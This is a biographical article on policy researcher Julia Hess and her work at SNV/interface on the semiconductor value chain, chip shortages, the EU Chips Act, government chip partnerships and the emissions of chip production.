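# Julia Hess: career and work on semiconductor policy

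## Education, AI governance and the first chip studies, 2019–2021

Julia Christina Hess is a policy researcher in Berlin who leads the chip programme of interface, a technology policy think tank called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) until 2024. She studies the semiconductor value chain (the steps, firms and inputs needed to design, make and package chips) and what European governments can usefully do about it. According to her current staff profile, interface's *Julia Christina Hess*, she has presented her work to the European Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy and at New York Climate Week, and she comments regularly in German and international media, including Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung and Politico. She found this audience partly because her first chip papers came out in 2021, when carmakers were cutting production for lack of chips and the European Commission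 had just announced a Chips Act.

Hess took a bachelor's degree in media culture and sociology at the University of Cologne and worked in press and public relations for scientific and cultural institutions and NGOs, most recently the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. She joined SNV in 2019. Her first SNV profile, *Julia Hess*, lists her as a student assistant on the project "International AI Governance" who was still studying for a master's in social and business communication at the Berlin University of the Arts. It lists her research interest as how new technologies change society, politics and media. She later completed the master's, according to an updated SNV profile.

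Until 2021 she worked on the overlap of AI and foreign policy. That year she was also a fellow at the AI Camp, a research convention run by the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German informatics society, with the federal research ministry. According to the society's *Ausgezeichnet* (2021), the camp took place online on a single day, 27 April. It was open to people under 35 working on or with AI, and THI, a technical university in Ingolstadt, advertised it as free for successful applicants. The fellowship therefore seems to have been a competitive place at an event rather than a research post.

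SNV was founded in 2008 to get government, business, academia and civil society to work together after the financial crisis. It turned to technology policy only in 2015. According to SNV's *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung will become interface* (2024), it changed its name that year because it was growing from a German into a European think tank and wanted a name that people abroad could pronounce. Interface states that it takes no money from companies directly affected by the policies it addresses. It relies mainly on public bodies, foundations and research organisations. Ministries in the Netherlands, Finland, Germany and Sweden, together with Finland's emergency supply agency, funded the chip work in 2020 and 2021, so some of the funders were also among those the papers advised.

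### How a chip comes about

Jan-Peter Kleinhans directed that work and co-wrote most of Hess's early chip papers. He had studied communication sciences in Uppsala and business informatics in Darmstadt, and he joined SNV in 2014 to work on the security of internet-connected devices. From 2018 he studied 5G mobile networks, especially whether governments could trust the companies that sell the equipment. This led him to study the chips inside that equipment, according to USCC's *Jan-Peter Kleinhans* (2022), a biography prepared for his testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

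Kleinhans published his first chip paper in October 2020, before Hess joined him. *The global semiconductor value chain* (Kleinhans and Baisakova, 2020) explains the industry to policymakers who had never had to think about it, and divides production into three steps.

The first is design, in which engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, most of it from three vendors based in the United States, and license ready-made blocks from firms such as ARM in Britain. Designing a chip for a 5-nanometre process cost more than $540 million in 2020. The figure in nanometres is a rough measure of how small a fab can make its transistors, and smaller transistors allow more to fit on a chip.

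The next stage is front-end manufacturing, in which a factory called a fab makes the circuits on a silicon wafer. One machine deposits a layer of material on the wafer, a lithography machine transfers the circuit pattern that determines where the material stays, and an etching machine removes the rest. The process takes hundreds of such steps. In the last stage, back-end manufacturing, a plant cuts the finished chips out of the wafer, tests them and packages them to protect them from damage.

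Some companies do all of this themselves, as Intel mostly does. Its rival AMD only designs chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a manufacturer that makes other firms' chips to order), makes AMD's processors, and SPIL packages them. This specialisation has made the industry fast and inventive but has left many steps with very few suppliers. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chips below 7 nanometres require, and five companies hold 90% of the silicon wafer market. Kleinhans and Baisakova conclude that no region has the whole chain within its borders and that self-sufficiency is unrealistic. They add that a government that controls a step with few suppliers can use it against others. The United States did this to the Chinese company Huawei from 2019, using export controls (government limits on selling chips, chip-making equipment or know-how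 abroad) that cut off Huawei's access to American design software and barred fabs from using American machines to make its chips.

In April 2021 Kleinhans applied the same reasoning to Europe. He argued in a paper that a 2-nanometre fab there had little business case and that governments risked wasting billions of euros on one. SNV's *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #2* lists the paper among its predecessors. Hess first appears in the chip work in June 2021, when Kleinhans and John Lee of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thanked her in the acknowledgements of *China’s semiconductor ecosystem* for helping to prepare it. She was also a co-author for the first time that month.

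### Counting research papers

That study was *Who is developing the chips of the future?* (2021), by Kleinhans, Pegah Maham, Hess and Anna Semenova. Governments were then arguing about where companies should build fabs. The four authors put the industry's research spending at about 18% of its revenue. They thought that who developed the technology mattered at least as much as where the fabs were, and they looked for a way to measure who was developing it.

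They chose three leading academic conferences: the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), which covers everything from device physics to manufacturing; the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), which covers circuit design; and the VLSI symposia, which cover both design and manufacturing. For every year from 1995 to 2020, they gave a country one point for each paper with at least one author working at an organisation there. A paper with authors in Belgium, France and the US gives each country one point, but the EU as a whole only one, so the national shares add up to more than 100%.

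Over the whole period, the United States and Japan scored 10,338 points and the rest of the world 8,187. American organisations took part in more than 40% of the papers on average and stayed at that level throughout. Japan's share fell from almost 40% in 1995 to less than 10% in 2020. The share of the EU, which in this count includes Britain, rose from 13% to 25%, with Belgium and France contributing to more than half of its papers at the end. China had hardly any papers in 2010, but its share reached about 4% in 2015 and 10% in 2020, when it overtook Japan. China, South Korea and Taiwan together contributed to more than a third of all papers in 2020, and the study concluded that the three countries had become more than manufacturing locations.

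The paper counts are a less clear guide to industrial strength. Europe contributed a quarter of the papers but had less than a tenth of world chip sales. That gap had lasted for decades, and the authors took it as a sign that Europe gets too little commercial value out of its research. Japan's share of sales fell from 49% in 1990 to 6% in 2020 while its number of papers also fell, but the authors state that their data cannot show whether one decline caused the other or they merely coincided.

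Two years later, Kleinhans and Hess returned to the question with the data scientist Laurenz Hemmen in a second edition, *Who is developing the chips of the future?* (2023), subtitled "RELOADED". It extends the data to 2022, for a total of 17,518 papers, and adds two distinctions. The first is between companies and academia, which here includes research and technology organisations such as imec in Belgium, CEA-Leti in France and Fraunhofer in Germany. The second is between the country of the address on a paper and the country where the company has its headquarters. A paper from an American company's laboratory in Bavaria, for example, counts as German by address and American by headquarters.

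Sorting institutions in this way can be hard even for people. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests for language models that Maham helped to write, includes the task of labelling contributors to 25 years of semiconductor conferences as universities, companies or research institutes. The list looks very much like SNV's own material. Paid crowd workers scored 0.91 out of 1 on the task, and the language model GPT-3 scored 0.77. Errors on that scale would not account for the large shifts that the 2023 edition reports.

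The largest change is the retreat of companies. Papers with industry authors peaked in 2003, and academia has contributed more since about 2010. The longer series also changes the picture of international collaboration. The 2021 paper said that collaboration had "substantially intensified", because the share of American papers with foreign co-authors rose from 11% in 1995 to 36% in 2020. In the yearly figures for all countries, the growth took place before 2010 and then stopped. Both statements are true, but the second gives less support to the hope that research would stay open while trade policy hardened.

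The new distinctions also help explain Europe's high score, which in good part reflects two excellent institutes with many foreign partners. In 2022 research and technology organisations contributed to 36% of the EU's papers, twice as many as EU companies did. In 2019 imec alone had 48 papers, while all EU chip companies together had 26. Since 2011 European universities and institutes have written more papers with companies headquartered outside the EU than with those headquartered inside it. The study describes these partnerships as an advantage, because foreign laboratories strengthen the European ecosystem, but also as a risk, because others may commercialise the results. Counting papers by company headquarters also removes hundreds from the EU's total, because STMicroelectronics has its legal seat in Switzerland although it does most of its research and production in France and Italy.

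China's figures also need careful interpretation. Its universities and institutes contributed to 86 papers in 2022, almost level with the EU's 90, but companies contributed to less than 20% of Chinese papers over the whole period. The authors suggest that Chinese firms were still catching up with the state of the art. If so, the count reflected a strong academic base well before China had a comparable industry.

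Kleinhans, Hess and Hemmen call their count a proxy and say that a full assessment should also include patents and investment. They add that most research never appears as a conference paper. This matters most for companies, because a firm that stops presenting its results may be doing less research or may only have become more secretive, and the count does not show which. The conferences have also together invited about 657 papers a year since 2004, with little variation, so a country can do as much research as before and still lose share when a newcomer does more. The study is good evidence of who takes part in research at the frontier, but it is a weak measure of who can make chips or sell them at a profit, and its authors do not offer it as one.

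### Why the chips ran out

By the time the first edition appeared, the world was short of chips. Forecasters expected the shortage to cut carmakers' 2021 output by 6.3 to 7.1 million vehicles, and makers of pacemakers and ventilators were struggling too. On 16 November 2021 SNV published *Understanding the global chip shortages* by Kleinhans and Hess (2021). They argue that several shortages were happening at once, at different production steps and for different reasons, and that all of them stemmed from six characteristics of the industry.

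Kleinhans and Hess list *division of labour* first. Thousands of specialised companies supply one another, and each has to excel at one thing to survive. *Capital intensity* is extreme, with a fab for 5-nanometre chips costing about $20 billion and a large one needing around 20 lithography machines at up to $175 million each. *Knowledge intensity* means high research spending and also decades of experience with a process, which money cannot quickly replace. Capital and knowledge intensity make it practically impossible for outsiders to enter the industry. In 2020 distilleries switched to making hand sanitiser within weeks, but Kleinhans and Hess remark that companies could not switch to making chips in the same way.

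*Long cycle times* are the fourth characteristic. A chip can require 1,500 steps. Processing the wafer takes 12 weeks on average and up to 20, and back-end manufacturing can bring the total to more than six months. *Transnationality* means that production crosses many borders and that no region can do without the others. Individual steps have also become concentrated in a few places over time, and South Korea and Taiwan now have 75% of the world's foundry capacity. The final characteristic is *lock-in*. Designers tailor a chip to the production process of one particular fab and cannot easily move it to another, and fab operators are reluctant to change machines or chemicals that work well together.

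A fab is so expensive that it is profitable only if it runs day and night at 80% of capacity or more. Owners therefore avoid building ahead of demand and keep little spare capacity.

Demand then jumped as people working and studying at home bought laptops and game consoles, and data centres bought servers. Kleinhans and Hess add that after the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, some Chinese companies began to hoard chips for fear that they would be next. They word this carefully and rely on press reports for it. The claim is plausible, but they do not estimate how much of the extra demand came from stockpiling and how much from the pandemic. Global chip sales in the second quarter of 2021 were 29% higher than a year before. Higher prices explain part of that increase, though forecasters also expected the number of chips sold to rise by 21% over the year.

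The industry had little spare capacity to meet this, as fabs were already 95% full on average in the third quarter of 2020, when the shortages began to show. Accidents such as power cuts therefore did far more damage than they would have in a quieter year. Kleinhans and Hess note that a fab can lose up to 12 weeks of production in one power cut, because a wafer spends 12 weeks or more there.

Full order books make it harder for a fab to recover from an outage. Suppose a fab finishes 1,000 wafers a week and each takes 12 weeks. About 12,000 unfinished wafers are then on the line, and an outage that ruins all of them destroys 12 weeks of output, even if the power is back within the hour. If 1,000 wafers a week is 95% of the fab's capacity, it can make only about 53 extra wafers a week, and catching up would take more than four years. If it were 80%, the fab could make 250 extra a week and catch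 up in 48 weeks. This is the worst case, since an outage need not spoil every wafer. Customers could not easily go elsewhere in the meantime, because other fabs were just as full and the design would not have fitted them.

In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas cut power to Samsung, NXP and Infineon plants. The plants stopped for several weeks, and the companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Kleinhans and Hess list the storm among 16 shocks since 2020, which also include fires, a drought in Taiwan and pandemic lockdowns at packaging plants in Malaysia.

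The carmakers' shortage had a different cause. They cancelled orders in the first half of 2020 because they expected a slump, and makers of consumer electronics took the free capacity. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, the carmakers had no chips in stock because they buy parts just in time. They also had little bargaining power because they accounted for under 12% of the chip market, and they could use only fabs whose processes were certified for automotive chips.

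ABF substrate, a thin insulating film that many processors and graphics cards need in their packaging, was also in short supply. Its suppliers had invested little for years because margins are low. Unimicron, a major Taiwanese producer, then had two fires within five months. Some of its customers turned to Nan Ya, a smaller rival with 6% of the market, which could not serve them all. By March 2021, supply was an estimated 25% or more below demand. Packaging plants that wanted to expand also had to wait 40 to 50 weeks for wire-bonding machines, which connect a chip to its package.

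Kleinhans and Hess argue that subsidies for new fabs would do very little to protect against the next surge in demand, because the owners would be under the same pressure to keep them full. They consider more transparency a useful first step, but one that does not create capacity. They think customers should pay for machines that stand idle in normal times, and they saw the first signs of this in 2021, when some foundries were negotiating prepayments and long-term contracts in return for guaranteed capacity. They also recommend that industries that depend on chips keep larger stocks. Toyota had done so, apparently with success, since it kept its lines running longer than most competitors. They see a smaller role for governments, mainly to encourage production in more places over the long term, and they later judged the EU Chips Act from this position.

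## The EU Chips Act, chip partnerships and export controls, 2022–2023

The European Commission proposed the EU Chips Act in February 2022. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Act has three pillars. One supports research and innovation, another is meant to attract investment in new fabs, and the third deals with monitoring and crises. SNV published three papers on the third pillar between June and September 2022.

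EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)46* gives the articles as the Commission first drafted them. Under that draft, member states would monitor the supply chain by continuously tracking orders, stocks and capacity to foresee shortages. They would watch "early warning indicators" chosen by the Commission and alert it to any sign of trouble. In a serious shortage, the Commission could activate a crisis stage and ask companies for data on their capacity, with fines for false answers. It could also issue priority-rated orders, which would oblige a chipmaker to fill one order before all others, even if that broke existing contracts. These orders would apply mainly to fabs that had received a special status under the Act or had accepted the duty in return for public money. The Commission could also use common purchasing, in which it would buy chips on behalf of two or more member states.

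### Who should watch the supply chain

Kleinhans, Hess and Denkena (2022) argued in *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #1* that companies should do the monitoring themselves. The Commission had justified involving governments on the grounds that existing industry efforts "look only at individual supply chains" and leave out some industries that use chips. A carmaker may know its own suppliers well and still not notice that makers of phones and medical devices are about to order from the same fab. The Commission therefore wanted to add up the demand for each family of chips on a shared forecasting platform.

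Kleinhans and colleagues doubted that governments could forecast this better than the industry. They compared one-year forecasts by several analyst and consulting firms with the actual size of the chip market from 2014 to 2021. The forecasts were off by about 6% on average, and errors above 10% were common. Around the turn of 2015, every firm predicted growth, but the market shrank.

An average error of 6% is slightly more than fabs' spare capacity in late 2020, so a government could not have used a typical forecast to tell whether supply would be sufficient. The comparison is rough because the forecasts are in dollars and prices also change. A forecast for the whole market also cannot show which chip will run short. But these limits apply to the industry too, which uses the same forecasts and was just as unprepared in 2020.

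The paper's better argument is that companies can act on what they learn. Suppose an earthquake stops production of a microcontroller, a small chip that controls a device. Whether a manufacturer has to halt its production lines depends on whether another microcontroller fits its product, how many chips it and its distributors have in stock, and whether another foundry can make the part. An official would need this information for every product, and even then could not change an order or redesign a circuit board.

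Their other two pieces of evidence concern data and staff. When the US Department of Commerce asked for information about the shortages in September 2021, it received 164 responses, of which only 44 came from chip companies and 55 from companies that use chips. The authors take this as a sign that chipmakers share little when they see no benefit and do not know who else will see their data. The count does not prove this, because a few large chipmakers could account for most of the market. The staffing figure is stronger evidence. The Commission estimated that it needed nine additional full-time staff for the entire Act, and the authors point out that just analysing the incoming data would take substantially more, even if member states collected most of it.

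They propose that governments and industry agree on disclosure standards instead. Customers often cannot find out where a company makes and packages a given microcontroller, and a common standard could require companies to disclose this. Each buyer would then see further along its own supply chain. This would only partly address the Commission's point, because nobody would add up demand across industries.

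### Mapping dependence

Hess was the first author of the second paper, which SNV published in July. In it, she and Kleinhans propose a different task for governments, value chain mapping, by which they mean a permanent study of who depends on whom in the chip industry. Governments and armed forces buy only about 1% of all chips and make none, so they do not learn about the industry by taking part in it. Hess and Kleinhans think updating the map every six months is enough, because market positions and chokepoints rarely change faster.

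The map has three levels. Inputs include design software, wafers, about 50 types of machine and up to 400 chemicals. Production steps are design, front-end and back-end manufacturing, each with many variants. Products are the chips themselves, in seven broad categories with quite different markets. For anything on these levels, officials would ask the same three sets of questions:

| Set | What a government would ask |
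|---|---|
| Market | How many companies and countries supply it? Who are they, how large is the market and how closely do suppliers and customers depend on each other? |
| Barriers to entry | How much capital and expertise does a newcomer need? What do patents, licences, certification and lock-in contribute? |
| Technology | What is it for, and is it new or near the end of its life? Do other industries use it? Does it matter for national security? |

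They suggest starting with a single input, such as the photoresists for extreme ultraviolet lithography, but do not work through the example. A photoresist is the light-sensitive coating in which a lithography machine prints the circuit pattern, and only advanced chips need the extreme ultraviolet kind. The third paper, Kleinhans and Hess (2022), *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #3*, covers much of what a government would need to know about chip-grade chemicals in general. A given chemical often has only a handful of suppliers worldwide, and fabs buy mainly from Japan, Europe and the United States. New suppliers face high barriers because purity often has to reach 99.999% or more, and a fab can take over a year to approve a supplier.

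An official with these answers would know that losing a supplier could stop an advanced fab long before a replacement was ready. They would also know which governments to call, and that the loss would hardly affect a fab making older chips for cars.

Hess and Kleinhans want one dedicated unit to do or at least coordinate this work, since trade, economic and foreign policy departments were each making partial maps. They suggest spending tens of millions of euros on it, about a thousandth of the planned chip subsidies. The grid is a sensible checklist, and officials can begin with commercial databases, which avoids much of the problem with confidential data. It is harder to judge whether the grid would lead to better decisions, because Hess and Kleinhans do not fill it in for any market or apply it to a past decision.

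### Four tools for a shortage

In September Kleinhans and Hess examined the crisis tools. They also considered export restrictions, which the Commission had raised in a recommendation alongside the Act, and national reserves, which Spain and some other member states were planning. They asked at each point in the value chain whether a tool would bring more chips to the industries that lacked them, and found none they could call effective.

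| Level | Common purchasing and national reserves | Export restrictions | Priority-rated orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Users need different chips, and nobody knows which will run short | Too heavy-handed when buyers could keep larger stocks | See manufacturing |
| Manufacturing | Not applicable | Not applicable | Slow, and at the expense of other customers |
| Equipment | Few fabs are under construction at once, and their needs differ | Likely retaliation, and a fab needs foreign machines too | Not applicable |
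| Chemicals and wafers | Possible help in narrow cases | Likely retaliation | Not applicable |

If the Commission places a priority-rated order in January, the fab has to start new wafers, which take four to six months to become finished chips. The order can move these wafers to the front of the queue but cannot speed up production, so the customer receives the chips in June at the earliest.

Lock-in also limits the choice of fab. For example, moving a carmaker's microcontroller from TSMC's 28-nanometre process to that of its rival GlobalFoundries would require a redesign that can easily take several quarters. Even at the right fab, the order can delay other customers' chips. If the fab is 95% full and the order needs 20% of its capacity, it has to postpone work worth 15% of its capacity, and some of the customers affected may also be short of chips. The order also achieves little if the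 fab sends its wafers for packaging to another company that does not have to hurry, or if the real shortage is of a chemical.

Kleinhans and Hess are most convincing about chips that one customer has ordered for one product. A modern car contains about a thousand chips, which differ between manufacturers and even between models, so a government cannot stockpile them as it would vaccines or masks. Their argument is weaker for standard products. They note in the July paper that many chips are sold off the shelf and that memory chips trade as commodities. A fab already making such chips could divert some to a hospital supplier in well under six months. The delay also matters less in a long shortage. The one they were writing about had lasted more than two years, so chips that arrived after six months would still have been welcome.

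Kleinhans and Hess concede some use for common purchasing and reserves of chemicals, gases and wafers. Every fab needs certain bulk and noble gases, and a public-private reserve of these might soften a shortage. But someone would first have to find out whether the gases that keep well are the ones likely to run short, and whether enough fabs could agree on the same approved suppliers. A public reserve might also tempt fabs to keep smaller stocks of their own. Kleinhans and Hess have the same worry about carmakers. Chips make up a small part of the cost of most products, so they think a company that cannot finish a car because it lacks a cheap chip should have kept more of them.

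In a note, they recommended that if legislators insisted on keeping the toolbox, the law should define a crisis precisely and limit help to sectors essential to society, such as the military, medical devices and energy. They also wanted any company asking for help to prove first that it had done everything it could to avoid the shortage.

### The final Act and the 2026 proposal

The Chips Act entered into force on 21 September 2023, according to European Sources Online. The final text keeps government monitoring, priority-rated orders and common purchasing, against the main advice of the June and September papers. However, its provisions on mapping and on the conditions for a crisis are closer to the papers than the proposal's were.

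The 2022 proposal used the word "mapping" only for a list of chip companies in each country. In January 2023, a European Parliament committee text, *Chips Act Compromise Amendments*, listed "mapping and monitoring the semiconductor value chain" among the Act's aims. The final Act requires the Commission to carry out a "strategic mapping" of Europe's chip sector, including its main users, technologies, bottlenecks and dependence on foreign suppliers. The Commission must start from sources such as public and commercial data, and may ask companies to provide more voluntarily. Hess and Kleinhans had recommended much the same, but with mapping instead of monitoring, whereas under the Act the Commission uses the map to draw up early warning indicators, which it then monitors.

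The threshold for a crisis also rose. Under the proposal, significant harm to one important economic sector was enough. The final Act requires a shortage that stops the supply or repair of essential products and seriously harms critical sectors, and it leaves the decision to the Council, where the member states vote. Priority-rated orders have become a last resort. The Commission must hear the fab first and may not place an order the fab is technically unable to fill. The customer must have taken suitable precautions against the shortage, much as the note had proposed. The list of critical sectors is far longer than the note's and includes banking, transport and food. None of this shows that legislators took their changes from the papers.

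In June 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the law with a Chips Act 2.0. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reports that an evaluation of the law's first two years found the EU still knew too little about chip supply chains to prepare well for a crisis. Data collection "remains fragmented and sensitive". Kleinhans, Hess and Denkena had expected this difficulty in 2022, and the Commission's remedy partly matches theirs. Companies would share aggregated data on a platform, and those that took part would not have to answer the Commission's individual information requests. This would give companies a reason to share data, which the three had found missing from the original Chips Act proposal.

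The proposal would also expand the crisis powers. Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the rules on mapping and monitoring, the definition of a crisis and the tools themselves stay largely the same. More companies would fall under them. Priority-rated orders could reach equipment makers, materials makers and packaging firms that hold a special status under the new law. This could close one gap that Kleinhans and Hess had identified, where a fab speeds up production but its packaging partner does not, though it would not shorten manufacturing times or reduce the lock-in of designs. Certain producers would have to join the data platform, and the Commission could demand information before the Council had declared a crisis. False or incomplete answers could bring fines of up to €300,000, a small sum for a company that can afford a modern fab. At the end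 of August 2026 the proposal was still going through the legislative process.

The Commission's analysis for the new law also resembles a map of inputs. An annex to its *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2026) has separate entries for design software, process gases, photoresists, masks and each main type of manufacturing equipment. The Commission had reason to look at dependence in this way because a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese authorities over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, had recently disrupted supplies to European industry. A forecast of demand would not have predicted that dispute, but a map of the companies that relied on Nexperia's chips could at least have shown how much damage it might do.

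### Partnerships between governments

The 2022 papers also recommended partnerships with friendly governments, since no region can make chips alone. In *Chip Diplomacy*, Hess and Kleinhans (2023) examined what such partnerships had promised, using more than 150 public documents, including joint statements, speeches and memorandums. They listed 15 partnerships between two or three governments, most of them led by the United States or the EU, and profiled nine in detail. For each, they asked how broad its aims were, whether it had a plan for reaching them and whether its priorities matched those of other partnerships. The Korea Foundation and the Mercator Foundation funded the project.

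Most of the partnerships did not mention training workers, although Hess and Kleinhans cite a Deloitte estimate that the industry would need about three million direct employees in 2030, up from two million in 2021. The US agreements with India and with Japan mentioned training in general terms. The EU and Japan went a little further and planned joint workshops on skills. Hess and Kleinhans accept that governments may prefer to train their own workers first, but still see a lost opportunity.

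The EU's partnerships concentrate on joint research, early warning of shortages and openness about subsidies, so that partners do not outbid one another. Hess and Kleinhans point out that this matches the Chips Act, which has a pillar on monitoring and crises. The United States wanted above all to make its supply chain less dependent on China. Back-end manufacturing is uneconomical to bring home because it needs a lot of labour and earns low margins, so the US uses its agreements to encourage companies to build it up in countries such as India and Vietnam.

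South Korea's dialogue with the United States has a working group on export controls, while under its partnership with the EU the two sides will only "exchange views" on them. American controls introduced in October 2022 had seriously affected the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, so South Korea had much to discuss with the United States. Priorities also changed in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which began in 2021 with short-term supply problems and had moved towards subsidies, export controls and research by the end of 2022.

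Hess and Kleinhans acknowledge that public documents contain only what governments are willing to publish. When the United States, Japan and the Netherlands negotiated over controls on chip-making equipment in early 2023, the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, said that "we're not saying anything about it". Hess and Kleinhans add that an announced plan may fail because officials lack the time to carry it out or because companies see no reason to take part. Their comparison is therefore a good guide to what governments wanted from each other in 2023, but it cannot show whether any partnership moved a factory or prevented a shortage.

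### Export controls

In the July 2022 paper, Hess and Kleinhans expect governments to use export controls "for better or worse" and ask that officials understand the market first. They do not object to the controls in principle. Officials need to know whether the target can buy the same product elsewhere, and to study second- and third-order effects, meaning the consequences for companies further along the supply chain and the reactions that follow. Even a government that dislikes export controls needs to map the supply chain, because another government's controls can cut off its industry.

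Kleinhans and Hess are much more critical of restrictions that Europe might impose to keep scarce goods at home. If the EU reserved European machines for a new European fab, that fab would still need machines from the United States and Japan, and they are sure that both countries would retaliate. Foreign customers would also come to see European suppliers as unreliable. They cite no earlier case of such retaliation, but the prediction is reasonable because European fabs also need foreign chemicals and wafers every day.

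*Chip Diplomacy* adds that coordinating export controls is a sensible task for partnerships between governments, because only governments have the powers it requires. It does not judge whether the US controls of October 2022 were right. Hess does not appear to have devoted a paper to US controls on AI chips. In her 2025 work on AI Gigafactories, she remarks that export controls limit China's computing power for AI but have not stopped Chinese developers from producing capable models.

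## The environmental footprint of chip production, 2024–2026

In 2024 Hess turned from security of supply, the subject of the papers on the Chips Act, to the climate, because governments in Europe and the United States were subsidising new fabs with little regard for their emissions. Europe had been able to overlook the problem while it had only 8–10% of world production and left most of the polluting work to other regions, but that would change if the subsidies succeeded.

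*Chip Production's Ecological Footprint*, published by interface in June 2024, was Hess's first long study as sole author. It covers water, waste and toxic chemicals as well as greenhouse gases. A large fab can use 38 million litres of water a day, as much as 300,000 people in Germany use. European fabs recycle 10–14% of their water, while those in Taiwan, where water is often scarce, recycle about 80%.

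Hess also found conflicts between EU policies. While the EU was preparing to subsidise fabs, authorities in four member states and Norway proposed restricting more than 10,000 PFASs, the "forever chemicals" that do not break down in nature. Fabs need some of them for lithography, and the industry expects that replacing many of these will take 15 to more than 20 years.

### What a fab emits

Chipmakers usually report under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a voluntary accounting standard that divides emissions into three scopes. For a fab, scope 1 covers direct emissions, mostly from gases used to etch wafers and clean machines. Scope 2 covers the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, from mining metals to powering the finished chip in a phone or data centre. Companies measure emissions in tonnes of CO2 equivalent, each being the amount of a gas that warms the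 climate as much as a tonne of CO2 over a set period, usually 100 years.

Fluorinated gases cause 80–90% of a fab's direct emissions. A tonne of nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) warms the climate as much as about 17,400 tonnes of CO2. Fabs can destroy much of the gas in their exhaust with abatement equipment, but gases with stronger chemical bonds are harder to destroy. NF3 has relatively weak bonds, so it accounts for only 22% of the industry's fluorinated gas emissions despite making up 70% of the fluorinated gas used. Carbon tetrafluoride (CF4), which has much stronger bonds, accounts for 11% of use and 32% of emissions, and it stays in the atmosphere for about 50,000 years. Abatement also takes a lot of energy, so a fab that lowers its direct (scope 1) emissions may raise those from the energy it buys (scope 2). Finding substitutes could take 5–10 years for the gases used in cleaning and more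 than 15 for those used in etching.

Electricity is the largest single source of emissions. In 2022, 13 of the 20 largest chipmakers got less than 10% of their electricity from renewable sources. Even these shares can overstate how much renewable power a company uses, because it can count its own supply as renewable by buying certificates for power that someone else generated elsewhere or in another year. Such certificates account for 84% of the renewable energy the industry claims.

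Scope 3 figures are the least reliable. The Protocol divides scope 3 emissions into 15 categories, and companies may report all of them, a few or none. Some use their own data and others use market averages. When a company adds a category, its reported total rises even if its actual emissions have not changed. Estimates of scope 3's share of the industry's emissions range from 20% to 79%.

### The projection for 2030

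The 2024 study ends by estimating emissions if Europe reached the Chips Act's target of 20% of world chip production by 2030. The figures are in millions of tonnes. The second column adds an allowance for scope 3 emissions, because the company whose data Hess used had a lower scope 3 share than the average large chipmaker.

| Year and energy supply | Emissions | With higher scope 3 |
|---|---|---|
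| 2021 | 10.67 | 13.67 |
| 2030, all energy renewable | 38.91 | 62.69 |
| 2030, 42.5% renewable | 70.0 | 93.3 |
| 2030, same mix as in 2021 | 83.7 | 107.3 |

Hess summarises this as a four- to eightfold increase. She calls the all-renewable case very unrealistic and expects a result between the other two, which would mean at least a sixfold increase.

Hess assumes that the world made 100 million wafers in 2021 and that Europe made 8% of them, or 8 million. In the projection, world production doubles by 2030 and Europe's share rises to 20%, which gives 40 million wafers, five times as many. Emissions per wafer also grow by 5.79% a year as chips become more complex. Multiplying 10.67 million tonnes by five and applying eight years of this growth gives the 83.7 million in the last row. But 2021 to 2030 is nine years, and a ninth year of growth would bring the total to about 88.5 million.

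The paper's emissions figures are almost certainly in millions of tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The paper gives the unit as "million metric tons of carbon equivalents", but another of its notes equates "carbon equivalents" with CO2 equivalents. If the unit did mean tonnes of carbon, the emissions would be more than three times as large, since a tonne of carbon forms 3.67 tonnes of CO2.

The data are a bigger problem because emissions per wafer and their growth come from one large foundry's reports, and that foundry may make quite different chips from the average European fab. The foundry's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The gap between the first and last scenarios implies that bought energy causes 54% of emissions, yet the paper puts the same company's scope 3 share at 51% in 2022. Both can be right only if the shares changed a great deal within a year or so.

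Hess compares the results with the 2021 emissions of the EU chemical industry (52 million tonnes) and of international aviation from the EU (70 million tonnes). The comparison probably makes chips look worse than they are, because about half of the chip figure is scope 3 emissions. Some of those emissions occur outside Europe, and others come from chemical plants already counted in the chemical industry's total.

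The European Court of Auditors concluded in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) that the EU was very unlikely to meet the 20% target, and cited a European Commission forecast of 11.7% for 2030. If that share also applied to wafers, Hess's method would give emissions of about 49 million tonnes with the 2021 energy mix. Even if Europe's share stayed at 8%, emissions would reach about 33 million tonnes, three times the 2021 level, because world demand and emissions per wafer would still grow. Her warning that European emissions will rise therefore holds even if the EU misses the target, though the increase would be less than eightfold.

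Missing the target would not necessarily help the climate either. Companies would probably make many of the same chips elsewhere, and in 2022 renewables supplied 19% of energy in Europe but only 4% in Taiwan and South Korea.

### What company reports show

The projection relied on one company because nobody had compiled figures for the whole industry. Hess and Semenova (2025) tried to do this in *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, using chipmakers' annual sustainability reports. They found 59 companies with a capacity of more than 100,000 wafers a month, which together had 82% of world capacity. Only 28 of them, with 68% of capacity, published usable data, so the totals are well below the industry's.

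Energy use by the 28 companies rose 125%, from 58,326 gigawatt-hours in 2015 to 131,278 in 2023. World wafer capacity grew only 80% in the same period, so more fabs cannot fully explain the increase. Hess and Semenova think more complex production is one reason. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines use about ten times as much electricity as the previous generation, although they can replace several older steps. Samsung, TSMC, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron used 69% of the total.

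Reported scope 2 emissions rose by only 71%, probably in large part because of certificates. Among companies that also published emissions based on the local power grid, the grid-based figures for 2023 were 50% higher than the reported ones.

In January 2026 Hess's team turned the data into a website, interface's *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*. According to the announcement, it collects more than 240 reports from 29 companies with 76% of world capacity. The website puts energy use in 2024 at 145,595 gigawatt-hours. The same page gives direct emissions of "nearly 64" million tonnes for that year, which looks like a mistake, since the team's own analysis implies about 20.5 million.

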